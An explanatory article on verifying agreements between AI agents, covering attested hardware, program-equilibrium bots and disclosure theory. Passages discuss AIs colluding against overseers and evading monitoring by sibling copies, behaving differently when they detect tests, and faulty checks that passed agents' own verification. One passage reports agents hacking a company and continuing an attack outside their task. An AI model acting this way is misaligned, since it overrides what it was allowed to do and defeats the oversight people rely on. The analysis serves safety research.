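In exchange, A has to trust the manufacturer to keep the keys safe, and the chip to keep B's owner out of the protected area. A must also trust all the other software in that area. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) gives the example of Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with such a protected mode. An ordinary processor sends the GPU its work and handles the text and weights, so that processor needs protection too. On a rented cloud machine, the user must also be able to inspect or replace the virtual machine's code, and needs a trustworthy operating system. Researchers have broken several kinds of attested hardware, often by tampering with the machine itself, which B's owner is well placed to do.

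Attestation can also replace slow zero-knowledge proofs about secret code. In *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (2021), the developer sends the code to a protected area that runs an agreed analysis program and releases only the verdict. Both sides can check beforehand that the area is running this program. This would let A check a much larger program than it could with zkPi, if both sides trust the chip.

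### Updates and copies

The hash in an attestation describes the code as it was when it loaded. If B can later download new code or weights, A's approval may no longer apply. A could instead approve a small loader that installs an update only if it comes with a valid proof that the updated program satisfies the clause, as in proof-carrying code. This is better than having A approve every update, which would be slow, and B's owner might need to fix a security hole overnight. The loader also has to refuse old versions, or B's owner could bring back one with a known flaw.

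Updates to a model's weights are harder to handle. Developers can prove that new weights came from the old ones by an agreed training step. But Xia and colleagues report that each proof takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof also shows only that the developers followed the procedure, so the new model may still behave worse than the old one. If the clause depends only on the shell, B's developers can change the models as often as they like.

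B's owner can also run a second program on another machine. Attestation can't rule this out, because it only shows that one computer is running the approved program. For the shipping deal, encryption solves most of this problem. The approved program creates a key pair inside the protected area, and the chip includes the public key in what it signs. A then encrypts its figures with that key. B's owner can still run other programs, but they can't read the figures unless the approved program passes them on.

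This works because the clause is about data that A controls. If B had instead promised never to bid against A for a port contract, the owner could keep the approved program running and have an employee or another AI place the bid.

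## Two programs that check each other

In the shipping deal, both firms have figures to lose, so each program should cooperate only if the other one will. Each program's action then depends on what it finds in the other's code. If A tries to predict B by running B's code, that code may start by running A's, which runs B's again, and neither program ever replies. They can't both avoid this by having more time than the other.

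If the two programs' actions are treated as unknowns in a pair of equations, the equations may have more than one solution or none. If each program copies the other, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are both solutions. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, there is no solution.

In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore imagined players as Turing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, before a game starts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Binmore still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. It also credits Luca Anderlini, who wrote on the subject in 1990, with one of the first results showing that no program is optimal in such games. No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates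 with every program except X. Later researchers mostly looked for pairs of programs that neither side would want to change. The pairs they found rely on comparing texts, on proofs or on simulation, and each method requires something different of the other program.

### Comparing texts

The simplest method is to cooperate only with an exact copy:

```
def clique_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_code:
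        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz used one in 2004 to introduce the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one side defects), two copies of this program get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

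Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result that describes every payoff an equilibrium can reach. In the form that Cooper and colleagues give, a set of payoffs is reachable if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random.
2. Each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hold its payoff down.

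In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. To reach a given set of payoffs, all players submit the same text, which plays the agreed actions if the texts match and punishes any player whose text differs. The deal can be unfair. For example, A could always cooperate while B cooperates half the time, which gives A 1.5 and B 4. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem describes what A and B could agree on but doesn't predict what they will choose.

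Comparing texts requires no analysis of behaviour, so Rice's theorem and the hardness results don't prevent it. It works even if nobody understands the program, but it is extremely fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy, or translating it from Python into C++, makes both programs defect. A list of approved texts would help only with the texts its author thought of.

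It is also inconvenient for A and B, which do different jobs and so need different code. They can't simply store each other's hashes instead, because adding A's hash to B's code changes B's hash, and updating B's hash in A's code then changes A's hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) solves this with a version of the recursion theorem for several programs. Both programs contain the same block of data, which holds a template for each of them. Either program can use this block to rebuild the other's exact text, compute its hash and compare it with the hash the other's hardware attests. When the hardware measures a finished machine image instead of source code, the program has to rebuild the image as well, which made the calculation about 100 times slower in Imamura's prototype. The two texts can differ, but the developers have to generate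 them together, and with the current tools a change to either program changes both.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it:

```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with fair_bot"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. It can cooperate with an opponent written in any language and style, as long as a proof exists that the opponent will cooperate with it.

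When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. This result is less obvious, since each program seems to need the other to cooperate first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% expected mutual defection. The programs cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if a proof system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □X → X, where □X means "X has a proof", then it can prove X.

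Suppose A and B are FairBots that different people wrote. Let a be the statement "A cooperates with B" and b the statement "B cooperates with A":

1. A's code gives □b → a, and B's code gives □a → b.
2. A proof of "a and b" yields a proof of each part, so □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
3. Together these give □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, "a and b" has a proof.

Each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

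Löb's theorem can look like a way of assuming what it sets out to prove. Its own proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, much like the program that contains its own text. Let X be "both cooperate", and let Ψ be a sentence that means "if Ψ has a proof, then X":

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "Ψ has a proof". Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of X, so □Ψ → □X.
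2. We already have □X → X, so □Ψ → X.
3. This is exactly what Ψ means, so we have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives X.

The same argument can't show that two FairBots defect. It would need the premise that if mutual defection has a proof, both defect, but nothing in FairBot's code makes it defect when it finds such a proof.

### Proofs of limited length

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, so FairBot as written can't actually run. Critch replaced it with FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of up to k characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem for it. Write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system proves

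□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) grows faster than E(O(log k)). Here E(n) is roughly the length of a proof that a given n-character proof is valid. The logarithm appears because any statement about FairBot_k has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits. The condition therefore means that the search limit must leave enough room to write down the relevant numbers and check proofs about them. For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is "they cooperate" and f(k) is simply k.

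Critch expected E(n) to be proportional to n in a well-designed proof system. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the details for a specific system, checked them in Lean, and proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The proof of that bound takes up about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines. The weaker bound is still enough, because k eventually outgrows any power of log k. But if every hidden constant were 1, the sixteenth power of log₂ k would stay above k until k reached about 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower, but neither paper calculates it.

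Trying every string in alphabetical order would also take time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof is the first string tried, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. A's and B's developers could arrange this by sending proofs with their code, as in proof-carrying code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls the FairBot theorem a "proof of concept", which seems fair as long as nobody knows how long the proofs must be for realistic programs.

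Critch proved that any two programs, not just FairBots, will cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The limits on their proof searches must be large enough and must grow with the length of the opponent's code.

### When a search finds nothing

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues proposed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against unconditional cooperators and gets 5.

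To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must also prove that FairBot defects against a defector, which means proving that FairBot's search fails. The search does fail, because the statement it tries to prove is false, but proving this requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, and Gödel showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore does its second search in a stronger system that includes this assumption. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

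With limited proofs, this result may not hold. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a bounded PrudentBot, but its behaviour towards itself and towards FairBot_k depends on whether the system can prove, in about n characters, that none of its proofs of up to n characters reaches a contradiction. This is an open question. If the system can't, these programs defect against each other.

The same difficulty affects any program that cooperates because a search failed. One example from Duclaux and colleagues cooperates with every program except one, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent has that program's text. FairBot_k has a different text, so the search fails and the example cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k must prove this within its own limit of k characters, and nobody knows whether it can. If the example compared the two texts directly, a short calculation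 would prove that it cooperates with FairBot_k. Developers who want other programs to recognise their program as cooperative should therefore make it cooperate when a check succeeds rather than when one fails.

### Friendly rules that lead to defection

Critch and colleagues found that a rule's apparent friendliness is a poor guide to its results. When k is large enough, these rules give the following outcomes against a copy of themselves:

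| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DUPOC: defect unless I can prove that you will cooperate | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD: cooperate unless I can prove that you will defect | Both defect |
| CIMCIC: cooperate if I can prove that my cooperation implies yours | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID: defect if I can prove that my cooperation implies your defection | Both defect |

DUPOC, another name for FairBot_k, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never exploits a cooperator, yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. A proof that both copies defect would cause them both to defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal how they work should first move from CUPOD-like rules to DUPOC-like ones.

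An earlier conjecture, which its proposers couldn't prove, was that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system that treats the labels C and D alike. In that system, swapping the labels throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, so the two programs must play opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

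Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. When k is large, DIMCID in fact defects against every opponent. It searches for a proof that either it or its opponent will defect, and defects if it finds one. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this weaker statement, and so cause DIMCID to defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects. Specialists missed this in a short program, which is a reason to have a computer check the predicted outcome of any real agreement.

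### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided proofs by running the opponent and copying its action, with a small random chance of stopping:

```
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded_fair_bot)
```

This program, called the ε-grounded FairBot, resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When two of these programs, A and B, play each other, A runs B, which runs A, and so on until one of them stops and returns C (cooperate). Every program in the chain then copies that C, so both players cooperate.

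Each run stops the chain with probability ε, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.01, the chain averages 100 runs, and the chance of more than 1,000 runs is about one in 23,000. Only one of the two programs needs the random stop.

Cooperation is stable only if ε is small enough. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. When ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

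A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. If it cooperates with probability q, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other program's average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

When ε is 0.4, a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating. Always cooperating (q = 1) gives the highest payoff, as the equilibrium requires, only if ε is at most 1/3. If defecting against a cooperator gave 4 instead of 5, the limit would be 2/3. A and B can stay well below both limits by choosing an ε of 0.1, which still requires only ten runs on average.

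Simulation becomes harder with three programs. If each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs can grow forever. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this but gives each program less information. If A sees B defect in a simulation, A can't tell whether B defected first or was punishing the third program, so A doesn't know which of them to punish.

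Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game a program has to simulate. The program passes each simulated program a shortened list, which places that program in an earlier round, so the simulations always end. Each program can then see from the whole history who defected first. With this method, equilibria can reach every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than it could secure on its own.

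Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other provably can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and the exact limits are still unknown. But private random numbers are enough for a similar folk theorem in games where each player's action changes every player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do.

### What each method needs from the other program

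A and B might choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that FairBot, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another. For example, the grounded program always cooperates if FairBot does, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for FairBot to prove that the grounded program will cooperate. PrudentBot and these programs also cooperate with each other if PrudentBot's test is relaxed slightly, which is necessary because the grounded program cooperates with a defector with probability ε. None of them cooperates with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. These results ignore limits on proof length, so the doubts about the bounded PrudentBot remain.

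Now suppose B will in fact cooperate with A, but its code is awkward to inspect. A's response depends on its method:

| A's method | Obfuscated B | Slow B | B in an unfamiliar style | What A needs from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | Defects | Defects | Defects | The exact text A expects |
| Proof | Defects, unless B's developers supply a proof | Cooperates if it finds a short proof | Cooperates if it finds a short proof | Code with a short proof of cooperation |
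| Simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates if it can wait | Cooperates | Code that A can run in time and that can't detect a simulation |

Text comparison fails in all three cases because B's text isn't the one A expects. If it were, neither obfuscation nor slowness would matter.

The difficulty of proving that B cooperates depends more on the length of the argument than on B's running time. A program that counts to a trillion and then returns C is slow, but a proof that it cooperates can be very short. Obfuscation is a much bigger obstacle. B's developers can still construct a proof, but a FairBot searching for one on its own could need exponential time. Neural networks pose a similar problem, and Cooper and colleagues consider this a practical reason to prefer simulation.

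Simulation works well on unreadable code, but it takes a long time when the other program is slow. Suppose B also uses simulation and does an hour of other work each time it runs. With ε at 0.1, A's chain of simulations includes nearly five runs of B on average, so A waits almost five hours. If A stops early and defects, it defects against slow programs that would have cooperated.

A simulation is also useful only if B behaves the same way in it as in the real match. In the theory, B receives the same input in both cases and can't tell them apart. A real system might check the clock or its network connection, cooperate if it detects a simulation, and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that can recognise when someone is testing them.

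The theory also concerns a single choice between C and D, whereas the clause in the shipping deal covers every message B will ever receive. Simulation checks one message at a time, so, like testing, it can miss a rare trigger. A proof can cover every message, so it is the better method for this clause if B's developers can provide one.

### Seeing only part of the other program

In practice, A may know only which family of models B belongs to, or how B answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent is, instead of the opponent's code. They consider players who can make undetectable changes, meaning that a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action. If both players can do this, they prove, reading code makes no difference to the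 stable outcomes, at least when nobody randomises over programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. B's developers could make this kind of change by using an obfuscated trigger that A can't find.

One experiment used eight simple programs, including FairBot_k and CUPOD, in simulated populations where programs that earned more became more common. It varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. It also varied caution, which is how sure a program must be, before it cooperates, that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with.

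Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the open question of proof length, so A can't use them to work out how much of B's code it needs to see. But programs that required complete certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify their opponent exactly.

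## What the limits mean for agreements between AIs

To make a deal, A and B need only enough confidence for what is at stake, not complete certainty. People disagree about whether reading code can give them that much.

### Three views of mutual inspection

The post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that one AI can't verify what another will do, but it relies on a theorem about arbitrary programs. A better argument is that advanced AIs are likely to be large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will output. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add that a network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so separately trained networks may be unable to read each other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025)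 objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible commitments. If these worries are right, two AIs could both intend to keep a deal and have no way to show it.

The opposite view is that the limits hardly matter, because an AI that wants partners can make itself easier to check. Critch and colleagues describe programs that would reward an AI for this, and DiGiovanni and Clifton think computers could become much better than people at making their inner workings legible. An AI would only have to rewrite the routine that handles the deal, and could drop that routine when the deal ends, so it wouldn't have to lose abilities or know which checking methods its next partner will use.

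AIs that can't prove their intentions might still cooperate by building a new program together. In a simple model, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each send a program text to a trusted service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player may then hand its move over to a machine. If both send the text "cooperate if both players handed over their moves, otherwise defect", neither gains by doing anything else, so their intentions no longer matter. However, each has to verify that the other really gave up control, and B's owner can keep a spare copy of A's figures much more easily than a player can keep a spare move.

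A third view is that inspection can support narrow promises but not general trust. Großmann holds this view of AI alignment, accepting that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions but denying that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. On this view, A may be able to verify that B never sends its figures to a third party, but not that B is a trustworthy partner.

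The evidence fits the third view best. AI agents have proved security properties of large compiled programs, while researchers still struggle to explain networks with a few dozen parameters. But if A relies on narrow clauses, B remains free to harm A in any way the contract doesn't mention, so A has to anticipate the important harms.

### How much confidence a deal needs

Suppose a kept deal is worth 1 to A, a betrayed one costs A 4, and no deal is worth 0. If A thinks B will keep the deal with probability p, accepting is worth

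p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

on average. This is positive only if p is above 80%. Suppose also that A starts out 60% confident, so it needs more evidence before it accepts.

Even if B's developers send a proof that B keeps the clause, A has to allow for other ways the deal could fail. Suppose A is 99.9% sure that its proof checker is sound, 97% sure that B's computer runs the code it checked, and 95% sure that the clause covers everything it cares about. If these doubts are independent, A can be at least 92% confident that the deal won't fail. Most of the remaining doubt is about the computer and the clause, so a more reliable checker would barely help.

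A might instead run 3,000 tests and find no violation. The strength of this evidence depends on how a dishonest B would break the clause. A program that breaks it on one message in a thousand has only a 5% chance of passing, but a program that breaks it only in response to a well-hidden trigger will almost certainly pass.

If B refuses inspection without explanation, A has to ask how often honest firms do the same. The table uses Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts the evidence:

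| What A learns | A's confidence, starting from 60% |
|---|---|
| B has a valid proof, with the doubts above | At least 92% |
| 3,000 clean tests, if three quarters of cheats are careless | 84% |
| 3,000 clean tests, if three quarters of cheats use a hidden trigger | 66% |
| B refuses, if 30% of honest firms and 90% of dishonest ones refuse | 33% |
| B refuses, if honest and dishonest firms refuse equally often | 60% |

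When most cheats use hidden triggers, even a billion clean tests would leave A's confidence at about 67%, because the tests can only rule out cheats without such triggers. A refusal need not end a deal between firms with a good history. If A starts at 95%, the more damaging kind of refusal in the table lowers its confidence to 86%, which is still enough to keep the deal.

A should give little weight to tests that B ran on itself. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote verified programs for checking the answers of automated solvers. Faulty work passed the agents' own checks several times. One checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict, and one comparison test compared no files because the file names were wrong. Independent reviews and tests found the faults in the checkers. The paper concludes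 that only checks the agents can't influence count as evidence.

Too much checking can also lead to worse results. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied how six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided whether to verify a teammate whose reliability the researchers controlled. The model that never came to trust its teammate did worst in every scenario with adversity. Of its deaths in the game, 99% came from a penalty for indecision rather than from misplaced trust. A game without that penalty might have favoured caution, but business deals also have deadlines.

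### Whether refusal looks guilty

If honest firms gain by proving their honesty, they should all do so, and only dishonest firms should refuse. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

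In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport it. In equilibrium, buyers assume that anything he leaves out is unfavourable, so he discloses everything relevant to their decision.

The argument depends on conditions that AIs often won't meet. One is that disclosure takes almost no effort and loses the discloser almost nothing. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose ulcer research would be useful to a patient, but who might have to teach the patient four years of medicine to explain it. An AI can also lose performance by making itself easier to check. Suppose the deal is worth 1 to B, but becoming checkable by A would make B plan worse routes and lose 2. An honest B would refuse, so A can't conclude from a refusal that B is hiding something.

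The argument also fails when honest firms can't prove that they are honest. Suppose 60 of 100 firms are honest, and every firm that can prove its honesty does. If 30 of the honest firms can't, the silent firms are 30 honest ones and 40 dishonest ones, so a silent firm has a 43% chance of being honest. If 54 can't, the chance is 57%, close to the original 60%. A should therefore be more suspicious of a firm that offers no proof for a small filtering program, which AI agents can now help verify, than of one that offers no proof for a large neural network.

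A further assumption is that buyers can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only some of the evidence. If they can absorb ten results out of a thousand, the seller shows the ten most favourable, and the buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst of those ten. A would have this problem with a selection of B's test results, but much less with a formal proof, because a computer can check every line.

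Honest parties may also have secrets that others could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 2 has a strong army and could avoid war by proving it, but inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew the weak point. Country 2 therefore refuses inspection. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers Country 2 too little territory and they go to war.

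Being able to prove things can leave a party worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that this happens in some equilibria when the receiver would use full information against the sender. For example, B's code might reveal the highest price B would pay for a berth in a crowded port. Once B can show its code, A might insist on seeing it and then charge that price. A zero-knowledge proof that B keeps the clause would avoid this, but only if A accepts the proof instead of the code.

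Some promises are too vague for anyone to verify. Grossman points out that a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" lacks the detail needed to check it. If A asks B to prove that it will "deal fairly", A learns nothing from B's failure to do so.

Grossman's remedy is a warranty on something buyers can observe later. For example, it is hard to describe how well a car is built, but easy to see whether it breaks down. A and B could use a deposit in the same way. If B deposits 3 with a neutral party, and A receives the money if B betrays the deal, A's loss falls from 4 to 1. Accepting is then worthwhile if A is more than 50% confident that B will keep the deal, so A's original 60% is enough without any inspection. A deposit works for late deliveries, but less well for leaks, which A might never discover.

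### Disclosing only to those who disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way to handle information that is dangerous to reveal. Each party commits to a rule under which it reveals its information only to parties whose own rules make them reveal theirs and carry out the agreed actions. In the war example, Country 2 would show its army only to a country whose rule prevented it from attacking the weak point. They prove that such rules can support any outcome the parties can produce together, as long as each party expects at least what it could get if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret.

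A version of the ε-grounded FairBot can do this approximately by simulating the other programs. It occasionally discloses or cooperates unconditionally, which lets a cheater gain slightly. With ε at 1%, that gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

In practice, A might see B's secrets as soon as it reads the rule in B's code. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the rule in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of A and B could read each other's full code inside a secure box and report only what the rules decide. If a copy tried to send out information that the other side's rule withheld, the box would delete its contents. A and B would have to trust the box and limit how often they used it, since even a yes-or-no decision could carry one bit of a secret.

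### Rewards for being legible

FairBot_k cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it rewards opponents for being legible as well as cooperative. Critch and colleagues note that a cooperative opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward if FairBot_k can't analyse it. FairBot_k also cooperates with programs that themselves reward legible cooperation, which could help the practice spread.

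Critch and colleagues leave open when a population containing such programs would come to reward legibility throughout. A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the initial mix of programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a legible cooperator gets 3 against FairBot_k, while an illegible program gets 1 if both defect. If a share s of the population consists of these FairBots and the rest treat legible and illegible programs alike, being legible adds 2s per game on average. If legibility also lowers a program's payoff by 0.5 per game, it is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of the population are FairBots. With fewer than that, developers have little reason to write legible code, and inspectors find few programs they can approve. A large customer or a regulator could give developers a reason even then by refusing to deal with illegible programs.

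### What different AIs can show each other

Two copies of the same model can compare hashes of their weights without understanding the weights. They also have to compare their instructions, because two firms can give the same model opposite orders. Even a complete match shows only that they will act alike in the same situation, so they could both defect.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain why philosophers disagree about what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the agent's cooperation is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. In experiments, standard learning algorithms have usually ended up at mutual defection, including in program games. Developers who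 want copies to cooperate therefore can't assume that identical code is enough.

Separately trained networks can't rely on matching texts and can't yet prove much about themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that such networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate.

Alternatively, A and B could take turns giving up harmful options, as in nuclear disarmament. A removes one of its options, B verifies this and removes one of its own, and they continue as long as neither would benefit from stopping early. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that AIs could do this by committing lines of code in turn. In general, deciding whether a game allows successful disarmament is NP-hard. If the players can also rule out particular ways of randomising, a version of the folk theorem guarantees that they can reach cooperation. A and B would still need to verify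 each step, which is easier for their software shells than for their networks.

A stronger AI may be able to simulate a weaker one in full, but not the reverse. Conitzer and Oesterheld apply this to the trust game, in which player 1 can send $10 to player 2, who receives $30 and can send some back. Without simulation, player 2 has no reason to return anything, so player 1 sends nothing. But if player 1 can simulate player 2 first, player 2 has to consider that it might be in the simulation.

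Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 with probability s and sends the money unless it sees player 2 keep everything. A player 2 that always returns $15 gets $15. One that always keeps the money gets $30 if player 1 doesn't simulate it and nothing if player 1 does, an average of 30(1 − s) dollars. Returning $15 is better for player 2 when s is above one half, so player 1 doesn't have to run the simulation every time. This fails if player 2 can tell that it is in a simulation.

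The ability to simulate a weaker AI can be used to harm it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues showing that simulation can make new threats possible and leave the players worse off. For example, a stronger AI could run a weaker one many times to find the largest demand it would give in to. The weaker AI therefore has good reason to prefer conditional disclosure or a proof about one clause. It can also check any proof the stronger AI supplies, since checking takes little compute.

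AIs can avoid much of this by acting through simple delegates, such as a verified shell that controls the data or money in the deal. Some of the infrastructure for this already exists. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes projects that run agents in protected hardware. It also describes ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for posting the results of checks on agents' work where other programs can look them up, though these results are only as reliable as the checks themselves. A delegate restricts B only if B can't get around it, so delegates suit promises about money in a locked account better than promises about everything B might do.

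### When humans don't want AIs to cooperate

Methods that help A and B protect their figures could also help AIs act together against people. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms' pricing algorithms might collude, and that some approaches to AI safety depend on AIs competing with each other.

People can suffer when AIs fail to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AIs that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower level. Each AI cares mostly about the quality of the service but gets a small bonus for choosing the lower level. If both choose 7, each can gain by dropping to 6, and the incentive to undercut the other continues until both choose 0. This is the only equilibrium, even though both AIs want almost the same thing as their users. A verified agreement to provide level 7 would help both the AIs and their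 users.

Misaligned AIs trying to make a deal against their overseers would face the same limits as A and B. They would probably be neural networks that couldn't prove their goals, and "help me against the humans" is a very vague clause. "Never report me to the overseers" is narrower, but proving compliance would probably require a verified program controlling the AI's messages, which the AIs would have to install without anyone noticing. Copies of one model are a greater concern, because they can recognise each other without a proof and may already be inclined to act alike. This matters for developers who use one copy to monitor another.

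AIs might also join in harmful behaviour without any verified agreement. Großmann quotes an agent from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as a reason to continue. It needed no proof of what the others would do, because it could see them doing it. An AI also needs little confidence in its partners if it expects to lose little when they let it down.

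### What human inspectors can demand

The mathematical limits apply equally to human inspectors, who also read code much more slowly than AIs do. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in conflicts between AIs and people, partly because AI systems are so hard to interpret. Clifton (2020) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that AIs also lack some of the signals people evolved to show their intentions, such as visible anger. Clifton asks whether AIs that are becoming harder to understand might make commitments while their overseers can still check them.

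People have other advantages. Developers choose how to build an AI, can keep records of its training, and can run it as many times as they like. They usually control the hardware, so they don't have to rely on the AI to tell them which program is running. An AI in their data centre can't simply refuse inspection, although it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Human inspectors can demand the same proofs that A demands from B. An AI can write the proof, and a proof checker gives the same result whoever runs it. People still have to understand the statement being proved, and they need a checker that the AI being inspected couldn't influence.

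People can't give an AI equivalent proofs, because they can't hand over their own source code. In a deal with a company, an AI would have to rely on contracts, past conduct or partial openness. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. Each already has a policy of cooperating once it is convinced that the other will, so the statement can be self-fulfilling, much like the proof that two FairBots will cooperate. But staff and policies can change after the inspection, and no one can prove that they won't.

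A regulator can require proofs without deciding whether a developer who offers none is hiding something. For instance, it could allow an AI to handle other firms' port data only if the AI runs inside a verified shell. Some honest developers would lose business because they couldn't meet this requirement.
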